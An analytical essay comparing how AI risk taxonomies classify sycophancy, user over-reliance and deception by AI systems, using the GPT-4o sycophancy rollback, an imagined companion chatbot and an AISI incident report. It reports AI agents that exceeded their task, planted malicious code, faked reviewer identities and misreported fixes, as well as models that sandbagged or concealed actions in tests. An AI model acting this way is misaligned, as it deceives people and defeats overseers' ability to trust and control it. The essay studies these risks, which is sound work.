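On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April because the model had become sycophantic, or too eager to please. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) mentions widespread reports that the model supported even delusions and destructive ideas. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

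A second and fuller explanation, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the reinforcement learning behind such updates. OpenAI scores the model's replies on several reward signals, such as whether they are correct, safe and popular with users. In simplified form,

total reward = w₁ × r₁ + w₂ × r₂ + …

where each *r* is the score on one signal and each *w* is the weight that OpenAI gives it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that its changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

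An example with invented numbers shows how a scoring system can favour flattery that nobody at the company asked for. A woman asks whether to put her savings into a café. A frank reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval carries 20 per cent of the weight and the main signal carries the rest, the frank reply scores higher overall, by 0.72 to 0.58. At 50 per cent, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.60. The flattering reply comes out ahead whenever approval carries more than 37.5 per cent of the weight.

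In this example, the chatbot's praise gives the user a false belief, probably helped by her own wish to hear it, and training rewarded the approval that such praise earns. This is deception under the definition based on objectives. It is also an ordinary interaction harm, because she trusts the chatbot's judgement more than she should.

The evidence about the reward is unusually direct because it comes from OpenAI, which chose the reward, though the company called its explanation an early assessment. The rollback resembled the test proposed earlier for the warranty chatbot, in which a tester changes the reward and sees whether the falsehood stops. The older version gave more balanced replies. But the update had also included changes to memory and more recent data, and because OpenAI reversed several changes at once, the rollback could not show how much the thumbs-up signal had contributed.

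The evidence of intent is much weaker. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, quotes OpenAI's first post, which described the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". A disingenuous adviser thinks less of the café than he admits, but OpenAI's account of the reward does not establish that the model had such a hidden opinion. A tester could present the same plan twice, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the replies. If the chatbot praised only the user's version, its praise would depend on whose plan it was, but this would not prove that it intended to mislead.

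Some of the harm involved no false belief. OpenAI reported that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A chatbot might tell a man whose brother has treated him badly that he has every right to be furious. The man may learn nothing untrue and still send a message he regrets. That harm would fall under interaction harms rather than deception.

Later research suggests that the problem extended beyond one update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 models affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did. In their experiments, people who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted that chatbot more and rated its replies more highly. If a company trains a model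 on such ratings, users' misplaced trust helps reinforce the misleading behaviour.

### A companion rewarded for time

Consider next an imaginary companion chatbot whose developer rewards it for every extra minute of conversation. A retired man talks to it each evening. When he says goodnight, training might teach the chatbot any of three responses:

- It asks an interesting question about his childhood.
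- It says that it will be lonely until he returns.
- It says that his daughter finds his phone calls tiresome, which is untrue.

All three could keep him talking and so earn the same reward. The question doesn't mislead him, but a year of such questions might make him lose sleep and become dependent on the chatbot. The remark about his daughter plainly deceives him, and it may damage a relationship that would have made him less dependent on it.

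The chatbot's claim to be lonely is harder to classify, but a tester does not need to settle whether software can have feelings. If the chatbot mentions loneliness in one conversation in a hundred but in half of all goodbyes, the claim is probably more a way to keep users than a report of any inner state.

Outsiders would struggle to tell whether the developer had scripted the claim to loneliness or training had produced it. They could read what the system said in chat logs, but they would need the developer's instructions and training records to learn what the developer had asked for and rewarded. The research on Replika users who felt responsible for their chatbot's needs is evidence that the chatbot affected them, but it does not establish that the company trained the chatbot to produce that feeling.

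### The agent that invented a reviewer

The third case is real and does not involve companionship. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, was testing AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Each agent had to solve a cyber security challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how some of the agents acted against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July.

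In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to put malicious code into a public software project on GitHub, a website where programmers share and review code. It appears to have mistaken the project for part of the exercise. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created fake identities to press one of them to approve the code.

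Willison (2026) reproduces part of AISI's technical paper on what happened next. When another GitHub user warned that the code was malware, the agent denied it, then used a second account to post a supposedly separate review that found nothing wrong. According to a summary of its reasoning, the agent planned to delay this post by a few minutes so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent also swapped the malicious code for a new version while publicly claiming to have fixed an accidental mistake. A human maintainer refused the change.

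The intended victim was not a user, and the fake accounts hid from him that he was dealing with software. He therefore fits poorly in DeepMind's interaction category, which concerned applications that engage a user in conversation. NIST's wider phrase, "interactions between a human and an AI system", covers him, but the problems NIST lists under it do not match his case. He did not over-rely on the agent or become attached to it, and he was rightly suspicious of its code.

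The deception also failed, because the maintainer saw through it. A definition that depends only on a false belief would therefore exclude this attempt, even though it was elaborate. The definition based on objectives handles it better, if it covers attempts. The law similarly punishes attempted fraud.

AISI reported that nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone and that the deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task. In the persuasion experiments described earlier, researchers had given Gemini the goal of changing people's minds. Here the agent's assigned goal was to solve a technical puzzle, and it misled a person as a means to that goal. But this was a test of a finished model, so it provides no direct evidence about whether training had rewarded deception.

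The timing of the post and the agent's reasoning behind it are good evidence that the agent was trying to make the maintainer believe a second, independent person had reviewed the code, although such reasoning may not fully explain what a model does.

The second is whether the agent understood that the maintainer was real. The evidence is mixed. iTnews quotes reasoning in which the agent thought it likely that "GitHub is genuinely real", but reports that it apparently took the developers for part of the exercise. A poker player who bluffs also means to cause a false belief, and nobody blames her because the other players have agreed to the game, whereas the maintainer had agreed to nothing. The agent's mistake might reduce its blame, if software can be blamed, but it would not have made the code less dangerous.

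AISI's test conditions limit what anyone can conclude from the incident. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, a combination unavailable to the public. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to infer that the challenge had no permitted solution. Willison was not surprised that agents attacked real targets in such conditions. The conditions seem to explain how the agents could do this, but they explain less well why an agent would pretend to be several people. AISI also found that agents sometimes exceeded their task even when they had the instructions needed to solve it properly.

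AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures do not measure a rate of deception, because most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort and some involved no deceit. Still, one well-documented case is enough to classify goal-directed deception by a language model as an "observed" risk. A guide that requires evidence of a risk, as NIST's final profile does, can no longer omit this one on the grounds that there is none.

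### When the user is the one deceived

Findings from developers contradict the simple rule that the AISI case might suggest, that interaction harms happen to users and deception happens to other people. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that several leading models sometimes acted covertly in tests designed to reveal such behaviour. For example, a model might withhold relevant information or deliberately do badly on an evaluation. Training against covert behaviour made it much rarer but did not eliminate it. The trained models also recognised more often that they were in a test, so some of the improvement may have occurred because they thought they were being observed.

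In these tests, the system usually misleads whoever set the task or checks the result, and in ordinary use that person is often the user. Suppose a coding agent reports that it has run all the tests when it has run none, and a programmer who has stopped checking its reports releases the software. The agent's false report and the programmer's overreliance were both necessary for the damage. Classifying the incident under only one of them would leave out a preventable cause.

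The table applies the three questions to all four cases and adds the evidence for an objective or an intention.

| Case | Who is or would be misled | What produces the false belief | Did training or the task reward it? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | The user | Flattery and agreement | Training rewarded approval | Good for the reward, weak for intent |
| Imaginary companion | The user | Claims that delay a goodbye | Training rewards time | Requires the developer's records |
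| AISI's agent | A software maintainer | Fake identities and a false review | The task gave it a purpose | Good for intent to mislead, mixed on whether it knew he was real |
| Covert behaviour in tests | Whoever sets or checks the task | Concealment or false reports | Varies with the test | Varies with the test; awareness of testing complicates it |

### How the AI Risk Repository separates them

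*The AI Risk Repository*, a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and its partners, is the most direct attempt to classify interaction harm and deception by the system separately. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) set out to combine the many existing taxonomies. The March 2026 version sorts 1,725 risks from 74 documents into seven domains with 24 subdomains. "Human-computer interaction" is the fifth domain and "AI system safety, failures and limitations" is the seventh.

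This scheme builds directly on DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy. It was developed through best-fit framework synthesis, a method that starts with an existing classification, applies it to new material, and changes it where the material does not fit. The 2022 paper was chosen as the starting point because it and its companions were among the most cited in the review and its categories were among the most comprehensive.

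One of the researchers first sorted 100 risks into DeepMind's six areas. The most common risks that didn't fit concerned failures of AI systems and weaknesses in their security, so the team added a seventh category and refined it in further rounds. In the last round, the team split one subdomain in two, separating systems that pursue goals that conflict with people's from systems that merely have dangerous capabilities. The definitions of both new subdomains include deception.

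The first six domains therefore come from DeepMind's areas, but the interaction domain changed a good deal. The repository replaces DeepMind's four risks with two subdomains. "Overreliance and unsafe use" combines anthropomorphism, dependence and the exploitation of trust, and "loss of human agency and autonomy" covers people who hand over too many decisions. Neither definition includes stereotypes, and the interaction domain no longer has a heading for nudging, deceiving or manipulating users.

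Because of this last change, the repository's records have no entry in the seventh domain for either the 2021 or the 2022 taxonomy, even though DeepMind warned in its 2022 paper that chatbots might learn to deceive people in pursuit of an objective, which seems to belong there. A reader who used the records to find documents that discuss deception by the system would miss both taxonomies. NIST's final profile has one entry in the domain, for lack of transparency, which is consistent with NIST's removal of deceptive behaviour from the draft.

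The coding rules probably explain the omission. Slattery and colleagues classified each risk as its source document presented it and assigned it to the single most relevant subdomain, though they accept that risks can span several. A risk presented as a consequence of human-like conversation would naturally go under interaction. This rule keeps the database tidy, but coders must choose one subdomain even when a risk involves both interaction harm and deception by the system.

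The repository's second classification could help, because it records whether a document attributes each risk to people, to an AI system or to something else, and whether the risk is intentional. Slattery and colleagues define an intentional risk as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. This is close to the definition of deception based on objectives, because neither requires knowing what a system thinks.

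The two subdomains differ sharply in the cause and intent attributed to their risks. Documents attributed 45 per cent of overreliance risks to people and 23 per cent to AI systems, and presented 58 per cent as unintentional and 12 per cent as intentional. Of the risks from systems pursuing their own goals, they attributed 8 per cent to people and 74 per cent to AI systems, and presented 14 per cent as unintentional and 52 per cent as intentional. The remaining risks were mixed or unclear.

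These percentages describe how writers present risks, not how the harms come about. They suggest that writers commonly blame users for misplaced trust, a habit already visible in DeepMind's first taxonomy. Interaction harm and deception also overlap somewhat, since documents presented 7 per cent of overreliance risks as the intentional result of an AI system's action. Slattery and colleagues warn that assigning a risk to either people or AI simplifies cases that arise from both. They had a single reviewer code each risk and have not tested whether outsiders would reach the same results.

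The GPT-4o update is a good test of the scheme because it fits two categories. It fits overreliance, because users trusted a chatbot that flattered them. It also fits the subdomain on conflicting goals, whose definition includes reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its designers did not want. Someone who chose the second category could record an AI system as the cause and the flattery as an expected outcome of pursuing approval. Under the single-category rule, however, whoever entered the incident would have to treat it as a problem of either trust or training.

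### Frameworks for severe risks

More recent frameworks for the most advanced models tend instead to separate manipulation from loss of control, and to leave out everyday reliance.

Companies can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to meet some of their duties under the AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the code's safety chapter requires them to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber attacks; and harmful manipulation. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025), commenting on the threats such models pose to elections, describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". Such manipulation targets large populations or high-stakes decision-makers through means that include persuasion and deception.

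By this standard, the retired man and his companion chatbot do not count, because he is one person and not a high-stakes decision-maker. The GPT-4o update reached enough people, but nobody was using it to distort their beliefs strategically. The GitHub maintainer is a harder case because his decision could have sent malicious code to many users, but "high-stakes decision-maker" seems a strange description of someone who maintains a software project. AISI's agent would more naturally raise questions about loss of control, because it acted outside what its operators had authorised.

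The safety chapter also has a narrow scope. The people who led the drafting assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the underlying obligations, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. The chapter applies to providers of the most capable models and not to AI systems built on them. DeepMind made a similar choice in 2022 when it decided to study "raw" language models. The limit is softened somewhat because companies should also consider the software into which others may build their models, where they can reasonably foresee it. A small firm that built a companion app on someone else's model would still usually fall outside the chapter.

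The code is more open than NIST's profile to considering uncertain risks. It invokes the precautionary principle for risks that can't yet be fully assessed with the available data. Companies should also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights, which could include widespread emotional dependence as a public health risk. It is unclear how far companies will take this. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that a taskforce of companies that signed the code was still discussing at its third meeting how to identify harmful manipulation.

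Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework commits the company to extra precautions once a model reaches certain levels of capability. In September 2025, the company added a threshold for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if someone could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a result. The framework deals separately with models whose reasoning could allow them to undermine human control.

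By using the word "misuse", this threshold assumes a person with a bad purpose. DeepMind's 2022 taxonomy had considered chatbots that might learn to manipulate users without such a person, and AISI's agent manipulated without one. Someone monitoring models for misuse might see none in that incident, while someone monitoring for loss of human control might overlook the social pressure on the maintainer.

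The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. It discusses manipulation mainly under malicious use, and loss of control under malfunctions. Companion chatbots and reliance on AI come under risks to human autonomy, which it classes as systemic. The report separates subjects that DeepMind's taxonomies grouped in one area.

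| Framework | Reliance and dependence | Manipulation of people | A system acting against its operators' wishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Repository | Human-computer interaction | Mainly malicious use; exploited trust under interaction | AI system safety |
| EU code | Not among the four named risks | Harmful manipulation | Loss of control |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No threshold of its own | A misuse threshold | A threshold for undermining control |
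| International AI Safety Report | Human autonomy | Malicious use | Loss of control |

All four taxonomies distinguish a person's reliance on a system from the system's pursuit of a goal. Sycophancy has no obvious category in any of them, because it is a behaviour of the system, does not require a malicious user, and affects what people believe about themselves.

### Separate causes or a shared reward?

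The best reason for separate categories is that each problem can occur without the other, and different people can fix them. Users can rely too much on a medical chatbot even when it is honest. Its developer might make the chatbot show its uncertainty more clearly or change the interface so that users check important answers. Neither change would have protected the GitHub maintainer. AISI responded to the incident with tighter controls on internet access, monitoring during tests, and checks that each task has a permitted solution.

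Disclosure notices would not have protected the maintainer either. An agent that is inventing human reviewers has every reason to omit the notices, so someone else has to detect the fake accounts.

Separate categories also help avoid misplacing blame. If every misleading reply counts as deception by the system, attention shifts from the company to the software, as DeepMind's researchers feared. AISI avoided this by listing its own decisions among the causes, including open internet access and the lack of monitoring built for the evaluation. Treating every misleading reply as overreliance instead blames users, who did not choose to weaken the signal that had restrained GPT-4o's flattery.

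The case against separating interaction harm from deception is that the same reward can produce both. A company that trains a chatbot on approval may find that it praises bad plans, that users become attached to it, or both. OpenAI named emotional over-reliance among the safety concerns that the April update raised.

OpenAI's account also shows how the division can cause problems in practice. Its launch-blocking safety tests concentrated on direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also tested for deception, but used those tests mostly to track progress rather than to block a release, and it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of the launch process. Some expert testers felt that the model was "slightly off", but no launch test measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update on the strength of those results, so user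 approval, which had helped cause the sycophancy, was also treated as evidence that there was no problem.

This is a strong argument against assigning interaction harm and deception to teams that do not talk to each other, but a weaker one against having two categories, because harms with the same cause can still differ. Doctors need to distinguish lung cancer from heart disease, for example, even though smoking causes both.

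The practical answer is to allow an incident to have both labels and to record the reward or task with them. GPT-4o would be labelled with overreliance and goal-directed deception, with approval as the reward. The AISI incident would be labelled only with goal-directed deception, with the cyber challenge as the task. The retired man's chatbot would be labelled only with overreliance if it just asked about his childhood, and with both if it lied about his daughter.

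Deception by the system and interaction harm should be measured separately even where they share a cause. After changing the reward used to train a chatbot, a developer could count how often it praises plans that independent experts consider bad, and how often users follow its wrong advice. If only the first figure fell, the new reward would have made the chatbot more honest, but the developer would still have to find out why people were not checking what it told them.
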